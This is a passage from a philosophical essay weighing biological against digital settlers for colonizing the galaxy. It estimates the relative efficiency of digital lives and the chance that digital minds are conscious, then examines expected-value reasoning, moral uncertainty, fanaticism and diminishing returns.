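| Safety | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Passing on knowledge | 4 | 5 | 1 |
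| Maturity of the technology | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Embryos and emulations rank equally on mass, duration, energy and development cost. These ranks are judgments and do not measure the size of any differences, but they suggest that biological settlers are expensive to transport only if they travel as living people.

Digital settlers can also be heavy if they are awake during the trip. Hein (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, estimated that a probe with computing power equal to one human brain would weigh about 260 tons with 2050s technology, including 200 tons of solar cells and radiators. Hein estimated about 100 tons for carrying a living human. But digital settlers can travel switched off, as data. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the connections in a human brain would fill 100 terabytes. At that size, a gram of storage as dense as DNA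 could hold about a million brains.

A human genome takes up far less room, around 6 billion bits, so the same gram could hold about 150 billion genomes. If a civilization is already sending machines to build homes for digital minds, it can add the instructions for making people with almost no extra mass and decide later whether to use them. Stored genomes would also make the dispute about crew sizes irrelevant, because a small archive could hold more genetic variety than any living crew.

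Armstrong and Sandberg assume a self-copying machine of 30 grams, because an acorn weighs about a gram and builds an oak from sunlight and soil. With the rocket needed to stop it, this machine would weigh 15 tons at launch if it traveled at 80% of the speed of light on fusion power, or 35 tons at 50% on fission power. Their cautious upper limit for the machine alone is 500 tons, from a detailed 1980 design. They estimate that a ship carrying human couples, life support and a factory would weigh thousands of tons. The 30-gram figure is optimistic, but if the machine had to be heavier, both kinds of settler would cost more, because both would depend on machines that arrive first and build.

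### What the delay costs

Stars shine whether or not anyone uses their light, so a delay wastes energy. The longer a settlement lasts, the less this matters. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates that a civilization that has spread through the Solar System would last 2.5 billion years on average. A ship moving at 1% of the speed of light would need about 10 million years to cross the Milky Way, while one moving at 50% would need 200,000. Sending biological settlers on the slower ship would therefore lose about 0.4% of a 2.5-billion-year future, and only at the stars set aside for them, since digital settlers could go everywhere else at full speed.

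People would also take time to fill the space available. Newberry estimates that the Sun could support about 2 × 10¹⁹ biological people at once. A founding group of 1,000 would have to double about 54 times to reach that total, which would take about 1,600 years if it doubled every 30 years and nearly 5,000 if it doubled every 90. Hein and colleagues expect that building free-floating colonies would take decades and that making a planet habitable could take centuries. These periods are all tiny fractions of 2.5 billion years.

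Delay matters more for travel between galaxies, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes leaving at 80% of the speed of light could eventually reach about 760 million galaxies, while probes leaving at 50% could reach only about 116 million. A civilization that slowed its whole fleet from 80% to 50% to carry heavier biological cargo would reach about 85% fewer galaxies. But it would not need to slow down if the cargo were a few grams of genomes.

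The probes also would not have to wait for working artificial wombs. They could leave on time and receive the designs by radio, as Hein and Baxter suggest for DNA printers. If machines can grow and raise people on arrival, sending biological settlers adds little cargo or delay, and their main drawback is the land and energy they use.

### How many lives a star can support

The most useful published basis for estimating *R*, the relative efficiency of digital life, is Newberry's work on how many people the future might hold, which treats energy as the limit on population.

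For biological people, Newberry starts with the United Nations' projection of 11 billion people on Earth in 2100. The Sun's total output is about two billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth. If habitats built around the Sun can support as many people per unit of sunlight, the Solar System can support about 2 × 10¹⁹ people. Newberry counts this as the number of lives per century, which in effect assumes that each life lasts about a hundred years.

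For digital people, Newberry assumes that a computer could run a mind on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses, and that only 1% of the Sun's output, somewhat more than 10²⁴ watts, goes to running minds. Dividing that power by 20 watts per mind gives about 10²³ lives per century, or ten thousand times the biological figure.

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) reuses these estimates to argue that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. Because of an arithmetic error, its table and Newberry's give digital life a much larger advantage in the Milky Way than in the Solar System. Newberry says that the galactic figure is the Solar System figure multiplied by the number of stars, which is at least 10¹¹. For biological people that gives 10¹⁹ × 10¹¹ = 10³⁰ lives per century, but the published figure is 10²⁵. The digital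 figure is correct, since 10²³ × 10¹¹ = 10³⁴.

| Region | Biological lives per century | Digital lives per century | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 10⁴ |
| Solar System | 10¹⁹ | 10²³ | 10⁴ |
| Milky Way, as published | 10²⁵ | 10³⁴ | 10⁹ |
| Milky Way, recalculated | 10³⁰ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴ |

The error doesn't undermine Greaves and MacAskill's argument, which requires only very large numbers, but taking *R* from the galactic rows would overstate it by a factor of 100,000. Newberry's figures for the reachable universe carry over the error, and a worked example in the same paper uses 10⁹ as the efficiency of digital life. The method correctly gives 10⁴ at every scale, because adding stars multiplies both populations equally.

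### Testing the ratio

Newberry's biological estimate uses all of the Sun's light, while the digital one uses only 1%. If both used all of it, the ratio would be about 10⁶. The 1% may be reasonable, since computers need cooling, repairs and factories, and solar collectors lose energy. But the biological estimate also allows for unused energy. It gives each person about 17 megawatts of sunlight, because most of the light that reaches Earth falls on oceans, deserts and clouds and grows no food.

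Carefully designed habitats could use much less power. Marin's team, whose work Hein and colleagues summarize, calculated that 0.45 square kilometers of artificial farmland could feed 500 people on a mixed diet, which is 900 square meters each. At about 200 watts of light per square meter, close to the average at Earth's surface, each person would need 180 kilowatts, about a hundredth of Newberry's figure.

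The power needed for a digital mind is even less certain. Hein estimated that emulating a human brain could take from 1 megawatt to 100 gigawatts, depending on how far computers improve, or a few dozen watts if someone found a revolutionary new method. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but that doesn't mean a computer could simulate one on the same power. Getting from 1 megawatt to 20 watts would require computers 50,000 times as efficient. If efficiency kept doubling about every 19 months, the historical rate Hein cites, this would take around 25 years, but the trend could stop well short of that.

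Dividing the power per person by the power per mind gives these values of *R*, which are new calculations from the published figures:

| Starlight per biological person | 20 watts per digital mind | 2 kilowatts per digital mind | 1 megawatt per digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 megawatts | 850,000 | 8,500 | 17 |
| 180 kilowatts | 9,000 | 90 | 0.18 |

Newberry's assumptions correspond to 17 megawatts of starlight for a biological settler and 2 kilowatts for a digital one, since the digital mind runs on 20 watts and only 1% of the starlight is available to it. Assuming greater efficiency for both gives 180 kilowatts and 20 watts, which is nearly the same ratio. But if emulations needed a megawatt and people lived in efficient habitats, *R* would be below 1, and biological settlers would need less starlight than digital ones. That combination is unlikely to apply, because a civilization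 able to settle the galaxy would probably have much better computers.

Building material, as well as energy, may limit the population. The ring-shaped world ship has about 100 tons of structure and shielding per person. At that rate, habitats for 2 × 10¹⁹ people would take about a third of Earth's mass, which the Solar System can supply. The countryside design has 800,000 tons per person, so habitats for the same number of people would take about six times the mass of all the planets combined. If people insisted on that much room, a shortage of material would keep their numbers far below Newberry's estimate, and *R* would be higher.

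Biological settlers who lived on planets rather than in built habitats would leave almost all of their star's light for digital settlers, because a planet like Earth catches only about one part in two billion of it. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that the Milky Way has well over 250 million rocky planets in habitable zones, so there would be room for a large population. *R* measures only what the settlers use, so it would greatly understate the waste if a rule reserved entire star systems for people who lived only on planets.

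### Larger and smaller estimates

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a much larger ratio. It estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10³⁵ biological lives, or 10⁵⁸ if digital lives are possible, which is 10²³ times as many. Newberry warns against concluding that each biological life could be exchanged for 10²³ digital ones. Bostrom wanted safe lower bounds, and assumed an average of only a billion biological people per star, which is less than most estimates of what Earth alone can support. With Newberry's 2 × 10¹⁹ people per star, the ratio would fall to around 10¹³. It would still compare two deliberately cautious totals rather than two uses of the same resources.

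*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers a case with a much lower *R*, in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. Ten minds for twelve months is 120 mind-months, so *R* would be 120. Shulman and Bostrom use this case as an illustration of how scarcity could favor digital minds, not as a forecast. It shows that digital minds could have a strong claim on resources even if *R* were far below 10⁴.

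### Better lives as well as more of them

Newberry counts lives, but *R* also depends on how good those lives are. Shulman and Bostrom think there are many ways digital minds could become *super-beneficiaries*, beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

Software can copy a mature mind as soon as hardware is available, whereas humans need nine months to produce a baby and many years to raise it. Digital minds need no physical housing or transport and do not fall ill or age. They might also think thousands or even millions of times faster than people, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one year. But speed alone adds little to *R*, because a mind that runs twice as fast needs roughly twice the hardware.

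Digital minds might also enjoy their lives more than biological settlers would. Evolution shaped human pleasure to encourage reproduction, so it soon fades with boredom and habit. Evolution may also have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve them nearly as much. Engineers could design digital minds without these limits, and perhaps give them pleasures more intense than any humans can feel.

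Other possible gains depend on what makes a life go well. If well-being is getting what one wants, engineers could create minds with wants that are easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. They might also create minds that want things more strongly than humans do, though the strength of wants is hard to compare between minds. If well-being includes knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds might surpass humans in all three. The most efficient size for a mind is also probably not the human one. For example, much of the human cortex processes fine visual detail, yet blind people seem no less aware than sighted people.

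These possibilities could raise *R* far above the ratio of populations, but other factors could lower it. Advanced technology could make biological people happier too, although Shulman and Bostrom expect this to be harder than designing new minds. They also describe how competition could push digital wages down to the cost of running a mind, and lead owners to often delete older minds in favor of newer editions. Billions of such short, poor lives might contain less good than we would expect from their number.

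Designs that raise *R* may also lower *p*, the probability that digital settlers are conscious. Faithful emulations are the digital minds most likely to be conscious, but copying a brain in detail probably takes the most computing power. A mind stripped down to save energy, or redesigned for bliss, may support a higher *R*, but it resembles a human brain less, which leaves more doubt about whether it feels anything. Someone who combines the highest estimates of *R* and *p* may therefore be describing two different kinds of settler.

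### A working value for *R*

A reasonable working value is *R* = 10⁴, meaning that each biological settler takes the place of ten thousand digital ones. Newberry's method gives this value at every scale once the slip is corrected, and the calculation with efficient habitats and 20-watt minds gives almost the same result. The value ignores any difference in quality of life, so it suits emulations of ordinary people better than minds designed for happiness.

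The true value could easily be a hundred times lower or higher. It would be near 100 if people lived in efficient habitats and each digital mind used 2 kilowatts of starlight. It would be near 10⁶ if people used light as wastefully as on Earth while digital settlers used nearly all of their light to run minds. Highly redesigned digital minds could raise it further, and emulations that need a lot of power could lower it to 10 or less.

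## What maximizing expected value recommends

Deciding how much of the settlement effort should go to biological people requires estimates of *p* and *R* and a rule for choosing under uncertainty. The standard rule is to maximize expected value. The planner multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. Under linear value, the view that twice as many equally good lives are always twice as good, a planner following this rule would devote none of the effort to biological settlers unless digital minds were almost certain to lack experience.

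### A model with two states

The simple model of the hedge, in which an all-biological galaxy is worth 1, needs only one more step to give a recommendation. That step, like the model, does not come from any published source. With a share *x* for biological settlers, the galaxy is worth *R*(1 − *x*) + *x* if digital minds are conscious and only *x* if they are not. Weighting these values by *p* and 1 − *p* gives:

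Expected value = *p*[*R*(1 − *x*) + *x*] + (1 − *p*)*x* = *pR*(1 − *x*) + *x*

Biological people are conscious in both states, so their share counts in full, while the digital share counts only with probability *p*. Moving one unit of resources from digital to biological settlers therefore adds 1 to expected value and subtracts *pR*. These amounts are the same for every unit, so a graph of expected value against *x* is a straight line, and its highest point is always at one end.

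If *pR* is greater than 1, all the resources should go to digital settlers, and if it is less than 1, they should all go to biological settlers. If *pR* is exactly 1, every split is equally good. Similarly, a gambler who cares only about average winnings would put everything on the bet with the best average return, even though spreading the money over several bets would be less risky.

With the working value of *R* = 10⁴, the expected values are:

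| *p* | All digital | 1% biological | 10% biological | All biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9,000 | 8,910.01 | 8,100.1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 4,950.01 | 4,500.1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99.01 | 90.1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.19 | 1 |

Sending biological settlers has the higher expected value only if *p*, the probability that digital minds are conscious, is below 1 in 10,000. Well above that, each 1% of the resources that goes to biological settlers lowers the expected value by about 1%. The exact reduction is 1% × (1 − 1/*pR*), which is 0.9999% at *p* = 0.9 and 0.99% at *p* = 0.01. Someone who is 99% sure that digital minds feel nothing would therefore lose almost the same percentage of expected value by hedging as someone who is 90% sure that they are conscious.

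A loss that is small as a percentage can still be large in absolute terms. Suppose planners reserve enough sunlight for 10 billion people on one Earth-like planet, and the same sunlight could support 100 trillion digital people. If the probability that digital minds are conscious is *p* = 0.9, the planners would be giving up an expected 90 trillion good lives for 10 billion.

### How sure a planner would have to be

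A planner with *R* = 10⁴ would prefer biological settlers only if they were more than 99.99% confident that the digital settlers were not conscious. Strong belief in a biological theory of consciousness is not enough. Suppose a planner is 99% sure that only living things are conscious, and would give digital minds even odds of being conscious if that is wrong. Then *p* is 0.5% and *pR* is 50, so everything goes to digital settlers.

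Such extreme confidence is hard to justify when so many specialists disagree. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) cites a 2020 survey in which about 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned toward accepting that future AI systems would be conscious, while 22% rejected or leaned toward rejecting the idea.

A lower *R* would strengthen the case for biological settlers more than a moderately lower *p* would. At *R* = 100, sending biological settlers has the higher expected value if *p* is below 1%, and at *R* = 10 it does if *p* is below 10%. If emulations needed so much power that *R* fell below 1, biological settlers would be the better choice at any *p*. But a planner who is unsure of *R* must use its average, which depends mostly on the highest estimates. If *R* is equally likely to be 100, 10⁴ or 10⁶, the average is 336,700, and *p* would have to be below about 1 in 337,000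 to favor biological settlers.

The same arithmetic applies to choosing between kinds of digital mind. Suppose a faithful emulation has a 70% chance of being conscious and an *R* of 10⁴, while a mind redesigned for happiness has a 30% chance and an *R* of 10⁶. The products are 7,000 and 300,000, so maximizing expected value favors the redesigned mind, even though it is less likely to be conscious.

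The all-or-nothing result assumes that *R* is the same everywhere. If some places suited biological people unusually well, so that *pR* was below 1 there and above 1 elsewhere, the best plan would include both kinds of settler. The planner would send biological settlers to those places because they had higher expected value there, not to insure against an empty galaxy.

### Is this a question of fact?

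Whether silicon can be conscious looks like a question of fact, because two people could disagree about it while agreeing completely about what makes a life good. Maximizing expected value is the standard way to handle such disagreements.

The probability *p* can describe a planner's ignorance about something that does not depend on chance. If the right computation is conscious on any hardware, that is presumably true everywhere and always has been. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), a book about how to act when unsure what is right, similarly defends assigning probabilities to moral claims, using a bet on the thousandth decimal digit of pi. The digit either is a 7 or is not, but someone who has not worked it out should be willing to pay up to ten cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it is a 7.

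Some of the uncertainty is moral, however. Two people could agree on every fact about the digital settlers and still disagree about what their lives were worth.

One reason is that they might value biological life for its own sake. If a planner thinks a biological life is worth *k* times as much as an equally happy digital one, the threshold for *p* rises from 1/*R* to *k*/*R*. At *p* = 0.5 and *R* = 10⁴, biological settlers have the higher expected value only if *k* is above 5,000, so a mild preference for biological life would not change the recommendation. Someone who wants the human lineage to survive, but does not much mind how many members it has, rejects linear value and needs a different calculation.

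Consciousness may also have borderline cases, as Mogensen holds. Digital settlers might then be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious, and further research would not resolve the matter. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Mind and Value* asks whether experiences come in degrees of consciousness, and whether a pain of fixed intensity would matter less if it were less conscious. The model could easily include degrees of consciousness. If digital settlers were one hundredth as conscious as people and their lives counted for one hundredth as much, *R* would fall from 10⁴ to 100. But facts about the settlers would not determine how much a given degree of consciousness should count, so the planner would have to make a moral judgment.

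*Mind and Value* also describes a tension between some forms of physicalism and the belief that consciousness has special moral importance. If consciousness is one physical property among many similar ones, it is unclear why a being's value should depend entirely on that property and not at all on closely similar ones. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* further concludes that physicalism casts doubt on whether a being needs consciousness to matter morally.

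### Minds that might matter without feeling anything

The best-developed argument for the possibility of welfare without consciousness is in *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), which notes that all the major theories of welfare tie it partly to a being's mental life. On some leading theories of mind, artificial agents built on language models have beliefs and desires, because having a desire depends on how a state guides behavior. On a desire-satisfaction theory of welfare, a being's life goes well when it gets what it wants. Together, these theories imply that an agent could have a good or bad life without experiencing anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say their case is not conclusive, but they think the uncertainty should change how people treat such systems.

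Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites Ladak, who concludes that AI systems with complex enough preferences and goals may have moral standing whether or not they are conscious, and Gunkel, who denies that moral status depends on any particular property. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* adds that access consciousness, without any experience, might be enough for moral standing.

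*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) treats a system's own lasting commitments and projects as the relevant feature. Deleting a system that has them, or irreversibly changing its memories and commitments, might harm it. But the paper does not rank such systems' worth against that of other beings, and it treats Veit's view that welfare requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, as a serious alternative. Veit's objection is natural, since it is hard to see for whose sake anyone should satisfy the goals of a thermostat that has a more elaborate control system but never feels anything.

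Even a small chance that Veit is wrong makes a large difference to the case for the hedge. Let *u* be the expected worth of an unconscious digital life, as a fraction of the worth of a conscious one. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 5% chance that desires or agency are enough to give a life value, and that such a life would then be worth 1% as much as a conscious one. Then *u* is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. With *R* = 10⁴, a galaxy full of unconscious digital settlers has an expected value of 5, compared with 1 for a galaxy full of biological people, so the planner would send only digital settlers even if *p* were zero.

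The break-even point for *u* is 1/*R*, or one ten-thousandth. The advantage of digital settlers could also be larger on a desire-based theory, because engineers could create minds whose wants take very few resources to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom point out that saying such minds have preferences requires no controversial assumption about machine consciousness.

This calculation averages over moral theories as if they were competing factual predictions. It is unclear whether a planner may do that, or how to measure different theories' values on the same scale.

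### Averaging over moral theories

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend such averaging. An option's choiceworthiness, on a given moral theory, is how strongly that theory supports choosing it. Its *expected choiceworthiness* is the average across all the theories a person finds credible, weighted by the person's credence in each. They argue that people should maximize this average, at least when the theories share a scale. People already handle uncertainty about physics, history and mathematics this way, and it would be arbitrary to handle moral uncertainty differently.

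A simpler rule would be to follow whichever theory one finds most credible. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord show that what this rule recommends can depend on how a person divides up theories. To adapt their example, suppose a planner gives 40% credence to a theory on which only biological people matter and 60% to one on which digital people matter too. The rule recommends digital settlers. The planner then notices that the second theory has two versions, one based on happiness and the other on desires, and gives 30% credence to each. The biological theory is now the most credible single theory, so the rule recommends biological settlers, even though both versions of the digital theory still recommend digital ones.

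The rule also ignores how much is at stake. In another of their examples, Susan is evenly divided over whether chimpanzee welfare matters, and has three options. Options A and C are each acceptable on one view and a very serious wrong on the other, while option B is a minor wrong on both. Option B seems best, even though Susan is certain that it is wrong. Expected choiceworthiness can therefore favor a compromise, but the example does not support sending both kinds of settler. Susan's compromise is almost as good as the best option on either theory, whereas a galaxy divided equally between biological and digital settlers is only about half as good. Under linear value, no split has a higher expected value than the better of the two extremes.

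### Whose scale to use

To average over theories, a planner has to know how an amount of value on one theory compares with an amount on another. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that this is sometimes easy. For example, if two forms of utilitarianism agree about humans but disagree about whether animals count, the natural comparison is that saving one human life matters equally on both.

A similar comparison works for settlers. Suppose digital people count as much as biological people on one theory and for nothing on another. Biological people have the same value on both, so a good biological life can serve as the common unit. If *p* is now the credence that digital minds count, the expected choiceworthiness of a share *x* is again *pR*(1 − *x*) + *x*. The threshold is still 1/*R*, so a planner who is 99.9% sure that digital minds do not count would give them the whole galaxy.

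Some philosophers see such results as a sign that something has gone wrong. In an example from Brian Hedden that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss, a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If the two theories are compared using the most obvious common unit, maximizing expected value recommends the policy unless one is more than 99.9999999916% confident that average happiness is what matters. The theory that values total happiness "swamps" the other because, in that unit, the gain in total happiness is far larger than the loss in average happiness.

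One way to prevent swamping is to give each theory equal stakes. The best option on each theory scores 1 and the worst scores 0. On the theory that includes digital people, a biological share of *x* scores 1 − *x*. On the other theory, it scores *x*. The average is then:

Expected score = *p*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *p*)*x*

Equal stakes move the threshold from 1/*R* to 1/2, which makes biological settlers far more likely to be the better choice. At *p* = 0.6, an all-digital galaxy scores 0.6, an even split 0.5 and an all-biological galaxy 0.4. At *p* = 0.4, the all-digital and all-biological scores are swapped. The graph is still a straight line, so maximizing expected value never recommends a mixture.

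MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose a related method, variance voting, for theories that have no common scale. It rescales each theory's values to have the same spread, which gives every theory equal influence. Applied to this choice alone, it also gives a threshold of 1/2. But they would not rescale two theories separately if they already share a natural scale, as these seem to.

If the two theories have the same amount at stake when *R* is 10⁴, a biological life must be worth about ten thousand times less on the theory that includes digital people than on the other. This is awkward, because a theory can include digital people without valuing biological people less.

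Equal stakes also mean that *R* doesn't affect the planner's choice. If engineers made digital life a hundred times more efficient, the threshold would stay at 1/2. In an essay in *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill raise a similar objection to scales based on the best and worst possible futures. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe people could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Moorhouse and MacAskill call it absurd that, on such a scale, this discovery would have cut the weight of views on which value grows without limit to less than a billionth of what it was.

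The scale used to measure value can easily determine which plan is recommended. Moorhouse and MacAskill compared a cautious plan, with a 90% chance of a pleasant but limited utopia, to an ambitious plan with a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. On one scale the cautious plan was much better, on another the two were almost equal, and on a third the ambitious plan was much better. They did not firmly conclude which scale was right, but thought that views without an upper limit on value should probably carry more weight in choices between good futures.

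A planner can use equal stakes only for moral uncertainty. Most people who doubt the value of digital lives do so because those lives might not be conscious, not because they think conscious digital minds would be worthless. If such a person puts the chance of consciousness at 1%, then *pR* is 100, and their moral theory favors digital settlers. Equal stakes would strengthen the case for biological settlers mainly among people who think digital minds would not matter even if conscious, or who are almost certain they are not conscious.

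### Betting everything on a small probability

Because the decision depends on *pR*, a large enough *R* can make up for any value of *p* above zero. With an *R* of 10¹³ and a *p* of one in a billion, *pR* would be 10,000. A planner maximizing expected value would have to give every star to digital settlers despite being 99.9999999% sure that they felt nothing. Many people would see this as a reason to reject the rule.

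Philosophers call the general problem fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it as the claim that, for any guaranteed amount of value and any probability above zero, a gamble with that probability of winning a large enough finite prize is better than the guarantee.

Wilkinson's main example also involves digital minds. A donor could spend $2,000 on bed nets, which would certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful computed lives possible. It has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson assumes that computed lives would matter as much as biological ones, but notes that the example requires only a possibility that they would have similar value.

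The fanaticism objection has little force against sending digital settlers if *p* is between 20% and 85% and *R* is 10⁴, because a bet with even odds and a ten-thousandfold prize isn't fanatical. The objection has more force at *p* = 0.1%, where an all-digital plan has ten times the expected value of an all-biological one but a 99.9% chance of leaving the galaxy without conscious settlers.

Ignoring very small probabilities would do little to change this recommendation. *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) describes views on which people disregard risks below some cutoff, such as one in a trillion. A planner with that cutoff would still give everything to digital settlers at *p* = 0.001. The cutoff would matter only if *R* were above a trillion.

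Defenders of fanaticism also distrust intuitions about small probabilities. Wilkinson cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. In another study, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Someone with similar instincts might see little difference between *p* = 0.01 and *p* = 0.00001, although they fall on opposite sides of the threshold when *R* is 10⁴.

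Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism has its own strange consequences. It seems reasonable to accept a slightly lower chance of success for a much larger prize. If a planner always accepts a 1% relative cut in the chance when the prize grows tenfold, about 1,375 trades will reduce the chance from certainty to below one in a million. A planner who rejects that final gamble must either refuse some earlier trade, however large the prize, or prefer each gamble to the one before it while preferring the first to the last. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on distant events they cannot affect, including what happened in ancient Egypt.

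Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that some of these arguments damage only the less plausible alternatives to fanaticism, and that the others also raise problems for fanatics. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that reason permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite.

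Tarsney also argues that in practice people should usually rank options by expected value anyway. The argument assumes only that one should never choose an option if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Because people are very unsure how much value exists elsewhere in the universe, the total value that could result from any choice varies widely. The option with the higher expected value then often gives a better chance of reaching every level, but only if the uncertainty about value elsewhere is large compared with what the choice can change. For the argument to apply to a choice about a whole galaxy, a planner would need to be unsure about a much larger amount of value elsewhere.

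Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone could think a gamble has the higher expected value and still accept a rule against taking it. A civilization might adopt such a rule for decisions it could not reverse.

A planner who is unsure which attitude to risk is correct can still end up acting as fanaticism recommends. Bentham's Bulldog argues that fanatical views dominate a person's decisions once the person gives them some credence, because long shots matter so much more on those views. That argument requires putting the rival attitudes on a common scale, which is as hard as it is for moral theories.

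Tiny credences could also favor biology. In an example from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, Doug can save ten lives by telling a mildly harmful lie. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism and gives 1% credence to an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, so the lie's expected value is infinitely negative. Similarly, if planners gave 1% credence to a theory on which letting the human lineage die out is infinitely wrong, maximizing expected value would require them to make sure that biological people survived. But on another theory, denying digital people a future might be infinitely wrong. With infinities on both sides, the expected value is undefined.

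MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord find no existing solution wholly satisfactory, but they note that infinite stakes cause the same problem under uncertainty about facts. They also suggest that absolutist theories might only rank options, without implying that one is infinitely worse than another. Planners do not have to settle this to use the two-state model, since *p* and *R* are both finite and *p* is probably not tiny.

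### If digital lives are bad

The model assumes that if digital settlers are conscious, their lives are good. But the efficiency that lets digital minds enjoy so much could also let them suffer on the same scale. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers might be able to create both misery and bliss beyond the range of human experience.

If the average conscious digital life were bad, the digital term in the model would become negative. Every unit of resources given to digital settlers would then lower the expected value, so all resources should go to biological settlers, assuming their lives were good. A higher *p* would strengthen the case for biology, because the digital settlers would be more likely to suffer.

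Suppose that digital lives would be either all good or all bad, and equally intense in either case. If a unit of suffering matters as much as a unit of happiness, digital settlers need slightly more than a 50% chance of good lives to come out ahead. MacAskill estimates that after allowing for moral uncertainty, bads should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods. At those weights, the required chance is about 80% or 91%. The table gives the expected value of an all-digital galaxy at *p* = 0.9 and *R* = 10⁴, where an all-biological galaxy is worth 1:

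| Chance that digital lives are good | Bads weigh the same | Bads weigh 4 times as much | Bads weigh 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8,100 | 6,750 | 4,050 |
| 80% | 5,400 | 0 | −10,800 |
| 60% | 1,800 | −9,000 | −30,600 |

Doubts about how well digital settlers would live are therefore a stronger reason to send biological ones than doubts about whether digital settlers would be conscious. At *p* = 0.9, a modest drop in the chance of good digital lives can reverse the decision, whereas *p* would have to fall below 1 in 10,000 to do the same. But sending biological people would be a poor remedy if planners could improve digital lives instead. With an 80% chance of good digital lives, and bad lives counting four times as much as good ones, switching to biological settlers would raise the expected value from 0 to 1, while increasing the chance of good digital lives to 95% would raise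 it to 6,750.

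## When diminishing returns or caution justify a hedge

The all-or-nothing result depends on value rising linearly with the number of lives. If additional lives count for less and less, a mixture is usually best, but the best proportions depend heavily on how fast the value of additional lives falls. Rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes favor a mixture only in some cases.

### Diminishing returns and the best split

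Economists often describe diminishing returns with a single number, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, written here as *g*. Doubling the amount of good life divides the value of one more life by 2 to the power *g*. At *g* = 0 that value never falls, so total value grows linearly. At *g* = 1 it halves, so every doubling adds the same amount and total value grows like a logarithm. At *g* = 2 it falls to a quarter, and total value approaches a ceiling.

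Adding *g* to the two-state model gives the best split. This calculation does not come from any published source.

1. If digital minds are conscious, the galaxy contains about *R*(1 − *x*) of good life, ignoring the comparatively few biological people. If they are not, it contains *x*.
2. Moving a small unit of resources to biological settlers removes *R* units of digital life in the first case. Each is worth [*R*(1 − *x*)]^(−*g*), and the loss has probability *p*.
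3. In the second case, the same move adds one unit of biological life, worth *x*^(−*g*), with probability 1 − *p*.
4. At the best split, the expected loss equals the expected gain: *pR*[*R*(1 − *x*)]^(−*g*) = (1 − *p*)*x*^(−*g*).

Rearranging gives:

*x*/(1 − *x*) = ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/*g*) × *R*^((*g* − 1)/*g*)

Take *p* = 0.9 and *R* = 10⁴. At *g* = 0.5, the first factor is 1/81 and the second is 1/10,000, so biological settlers get about one part in a million. At *g* = 1, the second factor is 1 and they get 10%. At *g* = 2, the factors are 1/3 and 100, and they get about 97%. The table shows the biological share for other values of *p*, still with *R* = 10⁴:

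| *p* | *g* = 0.5 | *g* = 1 | *g* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.000001% | 1% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 0.0001% | 10% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 0.16% | 80% | 99.5% |

With logarithmic value, the biological share equals the probability that digital minds are not conscious. But a small change in *g* changes that share a lot. At *p* = 0.9, the share is 0.6% when *g* = 0.8 and 43% when *g* = 1.2.

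Stronger aversion takes resources away from the more productive digital settlers because they need so little. At *g* = 2 they get 3% of the galaxy, and if they are conscious, that 3% supports about 290 times as much good life as an all-biological galaxy would. More resources would only enlarge an already huge population. If the digital settlers are not conscious, the biological settlers are the only people there, and every life matters a great deal. Cutting the biological share from 97% to 50% would lose about 33 times as much expected value as it gained.

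For the same reason, greater digital efficiency (a higher *R*) shrinks the biological hedge only when *g* is below 1. At *g* = 1 it has no effect, because each unit of resources supports more digital lives but each of those lives adds proportionally less value. At *g* = 2, raising *R* from 100 to a million increases the biological share from just over three quarters to 99.7%.

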